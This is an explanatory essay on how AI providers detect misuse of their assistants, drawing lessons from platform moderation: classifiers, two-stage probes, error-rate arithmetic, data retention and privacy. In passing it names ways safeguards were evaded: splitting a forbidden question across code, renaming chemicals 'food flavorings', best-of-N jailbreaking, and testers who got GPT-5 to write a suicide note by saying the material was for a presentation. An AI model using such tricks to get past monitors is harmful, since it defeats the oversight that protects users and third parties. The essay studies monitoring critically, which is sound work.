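# Lessons from platform moderation for monitoring misuse of AI assistants

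## Content moderation and usage monitoring explained

Content moderation is how platforms find and act on posts or accounts that break their rules or the law. Facebook, YouTube and other social media companies have done it for about two decades. Usage monitoring is the newer equivalent at companies that run AI assistants, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. These companies look for misuse by scanning and reviewing how people use their models. Misuse means using an assistant to harm others or in a way that breaks the provider's usage policy, such as asking for help with a phishing email or running a propaganda campaign through fifty accounts.

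Online platforms and AI companies both sort through an enormous amount of mostly harmless material. Software screens it first, people review some of what the software flags, and some users who did nothing wrong lose their accounts. Platforms have been learning from this process for much longer. How much of their experience applies to AI assistants depends on how similar the two systems are at each stage.

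### The stages of content moderation

Moderation begins with a published rule, such as a ban on threats against private individuals. Platforms usually give their moderators a longer internal version with examples and exceptions.

Platforms detect violations through user reports and automated searches. The main software tool is the classifier, a program that scores text, images or behaviour for how likely it is to break a given rule. To find known abuse images, platforms use hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Early classifiers looked only at content, and people learned to evade them by misspelling slurs or putting the words inside a picture. Platforms then began to rely on behaviour, according to *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, a 2026 essay by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team. A misinformation classifier might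 make little use of a post's content and rely instead on how fast, and in what pattern, accounts reshared it.

At the review stage, a moderator decides whether the flagged post breaks the rule, though platforms often let software act alone when the score is high enough. The penalty can apply to the post (removal, a warning label, less reach) or to the account (a warning, a suspension, a ban). Notice is the message telling the user what the company did and why. In an appeal, the user asks the company to reconsider its decision, and the overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that the company reverses. Platforms once chose whether to offer notice and appeal, but European Union law now requires both.

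### One conversation at an AI provider

Suppose a man spends several evenings telling ChatGPT how angry he is with a former manager, then asks how to find out where she parks and when she leaves work. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what should happen to a conversation like this.

The rule is in OpenAI's usage policies, which cover threats, intimidation, harassment and violence. The first obstacle is the model, which OpenAI trains to refuse instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, while still discussing violence as history, news or fiction. The question about the car park is hard to judge because it looks innocent on its own. OpenAI acknowledges that some risks show only in the pattern of a long conversation or across several conversations.

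Meanwhile, automated systems scan what the man writes and how he behaves, using classifiers, hash matching, blocklists and reasoning models (language models that work through a problem before giving a verdict). If they flag him, trained staff read the flagged passage, the conversation around it and any relevant history. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or escalate the case for closer review. If the offence warrants a ban, the company aims to cut off his access at once, close his other accounts and watch for new ones. If the conversation suggests an imminent and credible risk to someone else, the company notifies the police, which is called a referral.

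Notifying the user is the least firm step in the sequence. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says only that the company "may notify" the user with details and reasons. The user can appeal by email or through customer support, and OpenAI reverses the penalty if the appeal succeeds. Anthropic's process is similar. It warns users whose prompts it believes break its policy, and banned users can still log in to reach an appeal form, as Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains.

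So every stage of content moderation has a counterpart here. But the conversation also passed through quite different kinds of safeguards, which public argument about AI safety often conflates. *Preventing AI Misuse*, written in the GPT-4 period by Ben Clifford of GovAI, a research organisation, separates techniques that prevent a harmful answer from restrictions that respond to a user's earlier attempts. Prevention should be divided further into refusal and real-time blocking.

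**Refusal** is a behavior the model learns in training. It requires no other program and doesn't by itself affect the user's account, so the user can rephrase and try again.

**Real-time blocking** uses separate software to check a conversation as it happens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, describes a two-step check. A fast classifier identifies only whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower, specially trained model determines which kind of threat, if any, the reply falls under, and blocks high-risk replies. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that when the classifiers around Claude Fable 5 detected a request in a restricted field, a less capable model answered instead and the user was told. Anthropic can also steer a reply by giving the model extra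 instructions, for instance when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

**Later review of accounts** examines a user's conduct over time. At OpenAI, an account that reaches a set level of biological, chemical or cyber risk may undergo deeper automated review and sometimes human review. The company may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, withdraw some capabilities, or suspend or ban it. OpenAI calls this kind of enforcement "a coarse tool" because the same work can serve a defender or an attacker. Later review is needed because skilled misusers can spread a task over many sessions and accounts, and a check that examines each exchange separately and keeps no record will miss them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives this as the reason for storing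 conversations for a time, which not every customer accepts. To handle the volume, Anthropic uses software to summarize each interaction and then search the summaries for signs of account-level misuse.

The safeguards affect one another. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter boundary for refusals, which it switches on for accounts it considers risky. But each safeguard still needs its own evidence. OpenAI tested Astra, with the production safeguards switched off, on prompts written to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, and Astra refused 91.5% of the time. That figure reflects the model's training and doesn't measure how many attackers OpenAI finds and bans, or how many innocent security researchers it also bans.

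### Measuring errors

All of these systems make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is harmless use that the provider flags or punishes as misuse, and a false negative is misuse that the system does not flag. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says the company's filters may make both. The table shows invented counts for a classifier that scored 10,000 conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
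|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 80 | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless use | 120 (false positives) | 9,780 | 9,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Prevalence, also called the base rate, is the share of all use that is misuse: 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of all real misuse that the system flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are real misuse: 80 of 200, or 40%. This classifier finds most of the misuse, and most of the people it flags are innocent. Both statements are true at once, which is why a single "accuracy" figure is nearly useless here. (A program that flagged nobody would be right 99% of the time.)

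The threshold is the score above which a classifier triggers a flag or an action. If the provider raises it, the system might flag only 60 cases of misuse and 20 harmless conversations, so precision rises to 75% and recall falls to 60%. The right threshold depends on what happens after a flag. A provider can accept many false positives if the only result is that a different model answers, but far fewer if the result is a ban. It can also set different thresholds for different users. Anthropic may make its detection more sensitive for users who repeatedly break the rules, and relax it after a quiet period. A provider can also wait for repeated flags before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, explains that an organisation whose requests to GPT-5 repeatedly score as high-risk gets an error and a warning email, and loses access to the model if the requests continue past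 a deadline, usually seven days.

Published figures rarely cover the whole table. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that its monitor had a recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity on a deliberately hard set of examples. It gives no precision for the same test, so the effect on harmless users is unknown. Recall is harder to measure on real traffic because nobody has a list of all the misuse that took place. For Fable 5, Anthropic announced that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. That figure is the "flagged" column as a share of all sessions, and it combines misuse and false positives.

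Most harms are probably rare. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply in a sample of past ChatGPT conversations, and used the results to forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. The forecast is only a rough guide to how often people attempt misuse, because it counts bad replies rather than bad requests. But at rates close to this, even a good classifier can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

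### Whether the comparison is sound

People who have worked on platform moderation tend to recognise the arguments now going on at AI companies. *Speed-Running Content Moderation* compares safety work on Meta's AI models to "speed-running the last fifteen years of content moderation decisions". Maximilian Gahntz, then a policy researcher at Mozilla, had made a similar case early on in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here* (2023). He pointed to the image generator Midjourney, which had tried to stop sexual pictures by refusing a list of words about the reproductive system, including "cervix". Platforms had already learned that crude word lists also block medical speech. ChatGPT would write a flattering poem about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump, which led to accusations of political bias like those platforms had faced over their removals. Gahntz thought AI companies could start from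 what was already known, though he did not think platforms had solved any of these problems ("it is still awful").

The same dispute arising over two systems is fairly weak evidence that they work alike, and shared methods are better evidence. Like platforms, AI providers use classifiers, blocklists and hash matching, then human reviewers, then warnings and bans, then appeals. Some of the offenders are probably the same people. Katia Potapov writes in *Your generative AI product is evolving fast* that bad actors move systematically from one service to another. She has an interest in making this claim because she recruits members for the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against child sexual exploitation that runs a programme for sharing warnings about such people. But the programme's figures, which show more than 350,000 enforcement actions by participating companies, give the claim some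 weight.

The case against applying platform lessons to AI assistants starts from the fact that an assistant can refuse a request before there is anything to remove. A platform meets a post after somebody has written it, when the harm may already be under way. The Meta veteran concludes that the old question of whether something should stay up or come down is replaced by a better one about what the model should say. That seems right for replies, since a provider can answer in part, steer the conversation, or hand the request to a weaker model, and platforms had nothing quite like these options. But it seems wrong for accounts. A ban is still a yes-or-no decision about a person, based on a classifier's score and perhaps a reviewer's reading, so the platforms' record of mistakes is directly relevant to AI providers.

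Users write the content on a platform, but in a chat the provider's own product writes half the text. Potapov says this makes the provider "part of the production process", with more responsibility than a channel has. The law has not settled how much more. In a suit over the death of a fourteen-year-old who had grown attached to a chatbot, a federal judge declined to accept Character.AI's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, and the case was settled in early 2026 without resolving the larger question. The model's replies also help detection, because they give the monitor a second text to score. In OpenAI's biology test, recall was 87.7% on users' prompts, 89.7% on the model's replies and 94.8% overall, which suggests that checking each text catches some misuse that checking the other misses.

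Unlike a post, a chat usually has no audience, so AI providers lack the reshare patterns that platforms came to rely on and most of the bystanders who might report something. Providers can still compare behaviour across accounts, but the Meta veteran thinks they must rely on content far more than platforms do. That content may look harmless. Potapov gives the example of a blackmail message over sexual images, where the text can contain nothing explicit, so no filter flags it, and the harm happens later on another service. OpenAI also runs a public store of customised chatbots, user forums and a feed of shared creations, which call for ordinary content moderation.

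Finally, people tell assistants things they would never post. OpenAI says users bring fear, anger and personal talk of violence to ChatGPT after an attack in the news, and Potapov notes that companion products make the relationship more intimate by remembering the user and building rapport. These conversations contain many alarming words from people who intend no harm, so a classifier has more chances to flag someone wrongly. A false positive is also more harmful in a chat, because a stranger may read something the user had told no one else, whereas a moderator checking a public post reads what its author chose to publish. Platforms' scanning of private messages is therefore the closer precedent, and the findings on public posts probably understate how much a false positive harms the user.

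## What an AI provider can see

A monitoring system can assess only the data it receives, and the same request to the same model may leave a record that lasts for years or no record at all. For the man who asked ChatGPT how to find out where his former manager parks, OpenAI has his account, the question, and his angry messages from earlier evenings. If he had used a companion app built on an OpenAI model, OpenAI might have had the text but not his name. If the app's developer had rented the model from Microsoft, OpenAI would have had neither. If he had run a free model on his own computer, no company would have known that he asked.

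The table gives the usual position for each route. The exceptions are numerous, and some of them changed during 2026.

| Route to the model | What the model's maker usually stores | Whether it knows the end user |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | Whole conversations, until the user deletes them | Yes, by account |
| Developer access | Prompts and replies, for 30 to 55 days | Only the developer |
| Business customer with zero data retention | No text | Only the business |
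| Resale through a cloud company | Often nothing, though the cloud company may keep some text | Rarely |
| An app that somebody else built | Whatever the app sends, on the developer's terms | Only the app's developer |
| Open-weight model on a private machine | Nothing | No |

### Retention and access by route

Consumer chat leaves the fullest record, partly because people expect to be able to return to old conversations. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, chats stay in the user's account until the user deletes them, and OpenAI then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days. A temporary chat stays out of the user's history unless the user saves it, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

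Anthropic also erases deleted chats within 30 days. If a user lets the company train on their chats, it may keep them for up to five years with identifying details removed. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps chats that its automated systems flag as violations for up to two years, and the classifier's scores for up to seven. The published policy has no exception for mistaken flags, so a false positive could stay on file for just as long.

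Developers use the models through an API, which lets their software send requests and receive answers. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of this traffic for up to 30 days, and the logs may include prompts, replies and the classifiers' results. Anthropic also deletes API traffic within 30 days but keeps flagged material for the same longer periods, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* Google keeps prompts and outputs from its Gemini API for 55 days, according to its *Abuse monitoring*, and authorised employees may read what its filters flag.

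Google follows a different rule for most of its own models on its cloud platform. It may log prompts only after a classifier detects suspicious activity, and it stores them for up to 90 days. By default, it exempts customers from this logging if they have signed a master agreement instead of accepting the standard online terms. Google may therefore hold 55 days of a hobbyist's prompts and none from a company with a master agreement, though both use Gemini.

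Many developers build apps for other people, so the person typing is not the provider's customer. The provider sees the developer's account and whatever text the app sends. The user's name, payment details and history with the app stay with the developer. OpenAI lets developers attach a coded label for each user, which allows it to act against one offender without cutting off the whole app. But the label doesn't reveal who the user is, and somebody who opens a second account in the app may get a second label. Some intermediaries treat this separation between provider and user as a selling point. Cognition, which sells AI coding agents, promised that "customer data and identities never leave our side" in a statement that Anthropic published about its newest storage arrangement.

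Under a zero data retention contract, the provider does not store a customer's conversations after answering. Software still checks each exchange as it passes, but no one can review or search the text later. OpenAI has to approve each customer for this, and it makes those customers responsible for their own users' conduct. It still keeps account details and usage statistics. It also keeps any image that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse, because the law requires it to report such material. It reserves the right to exclude particular models from a customer's zero-retention terms, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, and staff could then read what the classifiers flag.

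In June 2026, Anthropic made 30 days of storage a condition of using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even for customers with zero-retention contracts. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six models under this rule, although eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models without retention for their own internal work. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A small group of approved reviewers may open it when, for example, an automated system flags something, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

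Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out other companies' models and do much of the monitoring themselves. Prompts that customers send to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure service never reach OpenAI, so OpenAI cannot connect an Azure customer's requests with the same person's ChatGPT account. Microsoft runs its own checks, and if it finds signs of abuse, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and replies for review, first by AI models and then, where necessary, by employees. For customers approved for "modified" monitoring, Microsoft does not store prompts and replies for this review or have employees read them.

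Amazon's Bedrock service used to neither store customers' text nor share it with the companies behind the models, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. That rule stopped being uniform with Fable 5. AWS's *Data retention* says customers can use Fable 5 only if they let Anthropic have their prompts and the replies for up to 30 days. But AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, a page from Amazon's European documentation that also covers the later Fable 5.1, says Amazon stores and reviews the traffic itself and passes nothing to the model's maker. The rules may vary by region, but a customer could still reasonably be unsure who can read its prompts. Google Cloud's rule for the same model is clearer, as it requires the customer to switch on sharing with Anthropic.

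The last route is to run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on a private machine. This requires no account and sends the model's maker no logs. Amazon applies lighter rules to open-weight models even when it hosts them. It keeps flagged traffic for OpenAI's other models but not for OpenAI's four downloadable gpt-oss models. People who expect scrutiny can switch to open-weight models to avoid it.

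### Reports from recipients and bystanders

Platforms have always relied on user reports as well as scanning. If someone sends a threat on Instagram, the recipient can report it, and the moderator then sees the message and knows that it frightened somebody. An AI provider rarely gets reports like this.

The best evidence of how much such reports matter comes from a 2021 survey of online services. In *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, Riana Pfefferkorn (2022) studied how services find abuse when they cannot, or do not, read what their users write. She sent questions to 58 people at more than 50 organisations and analysed answers from 13 people at 11 of them. The services ranged from WhatsApp, with about two billion monthly users, to Lobste.rs, a link-sharing site with 2,000.

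Pfefferkorn asked which of three methods each service found most useful against each of 12 kinds of abuse. The methods were automated scanning of content, user reports, and metadata (information about a message or account, such as the account's age, its internet address or how many messages it sends a minute).

| Most useful method | Kinds of abuse |
|---|---|
| User reports | Harassment, hate speech, self-harm, terrorism, misinformation, adult pornography, phishing and malware, copyright and similar infringement, bots |
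| Automated scanning | Child sexual abuse imagery |
| Tie between scanning and reports | Grooming and other sexual exploitation of children |
| Tie between all three | Spam |

Some of the 13 didn't scan content, which might have biased the result towards reports, so Pfefferkorn looked separately at the nine that did. Scanning did better in this group, ranking first for phishing and child exploitation as well as abuse imagery. Metadata ranked first for bots. Reports still ranked first in seven categories, including harassment, hate speech and self-harm.

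These are the opinions of a few mostly senior people, many of whom Pfefferkorn or her supervisor already knew. The survey didn't define "most useful". Pfefferkorn meant a method that finds a lot of abuse with few false positives, but respondents could have been thinking of cost or speed. The answers also predate the use of large language models as classifiers, which has probably made scanning better at judging a threat or a slur in context. I would not rely on the exact ranking, but the lead for reports on harassment and hate speech is plausible because the recipient knows things that even better software can't find in the text, such as who the sender is and what happened last week.

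When private messages are end-to-end encrypted, only the sender and the recipient can read them. The company running the service cannot scan them, so it relies largely on reports from recipients, who can forward messages to it. Pfefferkorn concluded that encryption most hinders detection of child abuse imagery, where scanning works best, and hinders detection of other abuse less. Stanford FSI's *Why Encryption and Online Safety Go Hand-in-Hand* makes the same point and adds that the most effective methods against this imagery are not the most effective against other abuse.

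A conversation with an assistant is private in the same way, but the company's position is almost the reverse. OpenAI can usually read the text but is unlikely to receive a complaint about it. A user who asked for a threatening letter has no reason to report it. The woman who receives it might, but she probably doesn't know that an AI wrote it, let alone which one, so her report goes to the email company or social network where she saw it. AI providers can therefore still scan content, which the survey favoured for child abuse imagery, but they mostly lack the user reports it favoured for harassment and hate speech. Zero data retention limits scanning too, since software can check each message but nobody can return to it later.

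Some outputs do reach other people, and providers accept reports about those. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, a ChatGPT user can share a conversation through a link or publish a customised chatbot, and anyone who finds it objectionable can report it. OpenAI also accepts notices from outside, aims to review them as quickly as possible, and promises to tell the sender whether it acted.

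The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested the reporting form that OpenAI offers to users in the European Union. In September 2025 its researchers opened an account in the name of Mimi, an invented 13-year-old girl from Dublin, and held two conversations with GPT-5, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. When the model hesitated, they sometimes told it that the material was for a presentation. It produced a fictional suicide note and a five-day plan for eating about 500 calories a day, with a warning that the diet was unsafe. The next day the researchers reported the 20 most harmful replies separately and watched Mimi's inbox for two weeks. They got one answer, after seven days, which did not identify the report it concerned, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*.

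The result is poor, but the test was narrow. All 20 reports came from one account and two conversations, so they are closer to one trial than to 20. CCDH counted replies, and OpenAI may have read the other reports without answering. Mimi was also complaining about the product, because she reported what the model had told her. The test therefore can't show how OpenAI treats a bystander who reports another user's misuse. It does suggest that the reporting channel got little attention at the time, and people who hear nothing back have less reason to report again.

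### Requests without results

The missing reports are part of a larger gap in what an AI provider can see. A platform hosts the abusive post and records much of what follows, including who saw it, who replied, and whether the target blocked the sender. When a user asks an AI model for an email that appears to come from a bank, the provider sees the request and the email the model wrote. After the user copies the text and leaves, the provider does not learn whether he sent it, how many people he sent it to, or whether anyone typed in a password.

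It is hard for an AI provider to tell whether an individual flag is correct. A fraudster, a novelist and a company training its staff to spot scams can all ask for the same email, and they differ mostly in what they do next, which the provider usually can't see. This also makes it harder for the provider to find its mistakes. When a platform misses a scam, victims complain to it and it can count some of its false negatives, but victims of a scam that an AI provider missed usually complain elsewhere, if they complain at all.

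A provider can see more of the results when the model works as an agent, meaning that it runs commands or uses websites itself. The outcome of each step comes back into the conversation, so the provider may be able to watch a break-in succeed or fail. Users also reveal results themselves, for instance by pasting in an error message and asking for a fix. But if an attacker uses several companies' models, each company sees only part of the work.

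Providers try to compensate by looking for patterns over time. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A user asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from a defender, but they are more worrying together. Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through.

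### The privacy objection

To see patterns, a provider has to keep people's conversations, and anything it keeps may be read by people the user never had in mind. From mid-May 2025, a court order in the *New York Times*' copyright suit required OpenAI to preserve temporary chats and chats that users had deleted. VentureBeat reported that one user's complaint that a judge could now investigate "deleted" chats drew more than a million views, and the software engineer Simon Willison predicted that paying customers might move to other providers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded by calling for "AI privilege", a legal protection like the one for talks with a lawyer or doctor. The obligation ended on 26 September 2025. The order had nothing to do with misuse, but it showed that a court can override a provider's deletion policy, including for data stored for safety.

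The second part of the objection is that people may stop asking about lawful but delicate things if they think someone might read their conversations, even if nobody ever does. Some evidence for this comes from outside AI. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, compared traffic to Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013, when newspapers revealed mass internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views of articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped suddenly, although reading them was legal. It is uncertain how far this applies to assistants. Wikipedia's readers had a government to fear, whereas most ChatGPT users may not think about monitoring. But they tell a chatbot more about themselves than they would reveal by reading an encyclopedia, and a person who hides suicidal thoughts from an assistant loses any help it could have offered.

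Businesses have reacted more visibly. Many companies in regulated industries told Anthropic they had difficulty using models with data retention, because rules govern who may see privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports. Anthropic had expected its 30-day retention rule to be unpopular and called it "essential" for catching attacks that span many requests. It softened the rule within three months, after what Willing (2026) describes in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* as pushback from enterprises.

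Providers have responded by letting software look for patterns while keeping their own staff away from the text. In OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, conversations stay on the customer's own systems, or on OpenAI's under an encryption key that only the customer holds, and automated checks run across related conversations. If the checks find something, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI learns only its category and severity, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, also lets customers keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts, and sends flags to the customer's staff, who decide what to do.

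Both designs address the worry about strangers reading confidential papers, but they make errors harder to correct. OpenAI may restrict a customer because of an alert that no OpenAI employee can check, and a customer who wants to prove its innocence may have to hand over the text the system is meant to protect. Anthropic's arrangement suits a bank whose password was stolen or whose employee is dishonest, because the bank wants to know about the misuse. It seems much weaker if the people who receive the flags are the offenders, though Anthropic still runs its real-time classifiers on the traffic. Under both designs, software still reads everything, so the objection to being watched largely remains.

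Neither system covers ordinary consumers. OpenAI designed Private Safety Processing for business and API customers, and it doesn't change the data settings on personal ChatGPT plans, free or paid. Consumers are the most likely to tell an assistant about their fears and family quarrels, and their privacy still depends on the provider's rules about which employees may read their conversations.

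## Automated detection and false positives

People can read only a tiny fraction of conversations, even if a provider stores all of them, so software has to check the rest. A strong language model would classify each exchange fairly well, but running one on all the traffic could roughly double the cost of the service. Anthropic therefore uses a two-stage check like OpenAI's: a cheap program screens all the traffic and sends the small suspicious share to a slower, better one. This saves money and reduces false positives, although most flags for a rare harm are probably still wrong.

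### Two-stage detection

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built around Claude Sonnet 4.5 to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system judges a user's prompt and the model's reply together, in three steps.

1. While the model works, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. A small program called a probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for harm. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. It updates the score as the reply grows and averages over recent words, so that one alarming word does not set it off.
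2. If the score passes a low threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, which Anthropic made by training its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 for the task.
3. The system combines the two scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. If the result passes a second threshold, the system blocks the reply.

Anthropic ran this system on real traffic in December 2025 as a "shadow deployment", which records what a system would do without letting it act. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. The probe can flag exchanges readily because a false alarm at the first stage uses only a little computing. The whole system needs 3.5% of the computing that Anthropic's previous classifiers used.

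Those earlier classifiers checked the prompt and the reply separately, and testers found ways to make each look harmless. They scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble it, or had the model refer to chemicals as "food flavorings". A classifier that checks both together is more likely to detect these tricks.

Any two-stage design is limited because harmful exchanges that the first stage misses never reach the second. If each stage catches 90% of the harmful exchanges that reach it, the whole system catches 81%. Cunningham and colleagues don't report recall on real misuse. They rely on red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to break the system. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, the red-teamers found one serious weakness, and none found a method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. This is good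 evidence that the system is hard to defeat, but it doesn't show how many of the 500 refusals would be correct.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google (2026) reported both kinds of error for a similar system in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks and compared them with language models that they asked to classify the same prompts. The table shows the probe they selected for further work and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the language model with the lowest overall error.

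| Test set | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts wrongly flagged** | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Security conversations over several turns | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | |
| Short, direct requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests that build up over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Requests disguised in a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |

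The probe was about ten times as likely to flag a harmless security question as an ordinary coding request, partly by design. When Kramár and colleagues set the threshold, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on a harmless security question. They reasoned that real attacks are very rare, that ordinary users should almost never be flagged, and that an occasional mistake about a security question was acceptable. This suits most customers, but security professionals face most of the errors.

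They also tested a two-stage version that differs from Anthropic's. The probe classifies a prompt by itself when its score is very high or very low, and passes only uncertain cases to a language model. With about 8% of prompts passed on, the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. The findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini, but the table describes research tests, so the live error rates may differ.

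Newer system cards add only a little to the recall figures OpenAI gave for GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports fewer unnecessary refusals for GPT-6 Astra than for earlier models, but this result also comes from a test of the model without its outer safeguards. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1 produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. This comparison ranks the three models but does not give an error rate for any of them.

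### Precision when misuse is rare

A monitor's precision depends on three numbers. Let *p* be the prevalence of misuse, *r* the recall, and *f* the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless exchanges that the monitor flags. Out of *N* exchanges, *pN* are misuse and the monitor flags *r* of those, which makes *prN* correct flags. The other (1 − *p*)*N* exchanges are harmless and the monitor flags *f* of them, which makes *f*(1 − *p*)*N* false ones. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

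precision = *pr* ÷ (*pr* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose that 10 exchanges in every million really seek help with a weapon. Nobody outside the companies knows the true figure, and the companies may not know it either. A system that refuses 0.05% of exchanges would refuse 500 in every million. Even if it caught all 10 harmful ones, the other 490 refusals would be false positives. Its precision could therefore be no higher than 2%, even though its false-positive rate would be just under 0.05%.

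The next table keeps the classifier the same, with 90% recall and a 0.05% false-positive rate, and changes only the prevalence.

| Misuse per million exchanges | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 500 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 495 | 95% |

So a provider could have a trustworthy spam detector and a very untrustworthy weapons detector, even if both were equally good at telling harmful text from harmless. Better technology helps, but with ten harmful exchanges per million, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000, fifty times lower than in the example, for half the flags to be right.

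The second stage helps because it starts with a higher proportion of harmful exchanges. If the probe passes 55,000 exchanges to the second classifier, including all ten harmful ones, then one in 5,500 of the exchanges that classifier checks is harmful, instead of one in 100,000.

A flag with 2% precision is still informative, because it raises the chance that an exchange is harmful from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50. That easily justifies withholding one reply about nerve agents or having someone review the exchange, but not treating the user as guilty, since 49 out of 50 flagged users would be innocent.

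### Repeated flags on one account

Published error rates usually describe single exchanges, but bans apply to whole accounts, and a classifier has many chances to wrongly flag a busy account. If the false-positive rate is 0.05% and errors are independent, the chance that 1,000 harmless exchanges all pass is 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. A user who has done nothing wrong therefore has a 39% chance of at least one flag. That chance is 5% after 100 exchanges and 92% after 5,000, which a programmer who works with an AI agent all day might reach fairly quickly.

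A provider that banned people automatically after one flag would therefore mostly ban its most active customers. Requiring several flags would greatly reduce wrongful bans. Under the same assumptions, only 1.4% of innocent users would collect three or more flags in 1,000 exchanges, but among a million such users that would still mean about 14,000 wrongful bans.

The errors are not independent. Suppose that one user in a hundred works in computer security, and that all the false positives fall on this group. The average false-positive rate is still 0.05%, but for these users it is 5%. A three-flag rule doesn't help the other users, because they get no false flags. It bans nearly all the security workers, who can each expect five flags in every 100 harmless exchanges.

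This example is extreme, but real errors also cluster. Google's probe performed much worse on security questions than on ordinary coding, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Errors also cluster within a conversation. When Anthropic's cyber safeguards blocked security researchers in April 2026, earlier material in a session could make the system reject even a simple follow-up message, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Five flags from one such session are therefore much weaker evidence of misuse than five independent flags.

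If a provider counted flagged conversations instead of flagged messages before banning anyone, it would avoid some of the error that comes from counting the same problem more than once. This would not help a security worker whose separate conversations all look suspicious for the same innocent reason. To avoid wrongly banning that worker, somebody has to find out what the work is, or the provider has to learn which subjects its classifier misclassifies.

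### Anthropic's audit of its own classifiers

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that uses Claude to summarise conversations, groups the summaries by topic, and gives each group a title. Anthropic uses the tool to find linked accounts, and it also turned out to be a good way to audit classifiers.

The researchers took a random sample of conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5, and treated this rating as correct. For each group of conversations, they compared the average rating with the share that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 0 would mean the two measures were unrelated and 1 that they rose and fell exactly together. Groups with many flags but low ratings probably contained false positives, while those with few flags but high ratings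 probably contained misuse that the classifiers had missed.

The classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with a résumé or job application. Tamkin and colleagues suspected that the names, addresses and other personal details in these documents were the cause, because such details also appear when somebody tries to track another person. The classifiers also flagged harmless programming questions that touched on security or networking, requests for advice on choosing a profile picture, and Dungeons & Dragons players, whose notes on a character's armour, hit points and sword damage look violent out of context.

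The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit material, which broke Anthropic's policy just as the originals did. They flagged 60% of conversations in a group that asked for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group that wanted unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The same classifiers flagged job-seekers too often, so moving one threshold could not have fixed both errors. The better remedy was to retrain the classifiers on the topics they misclassified.

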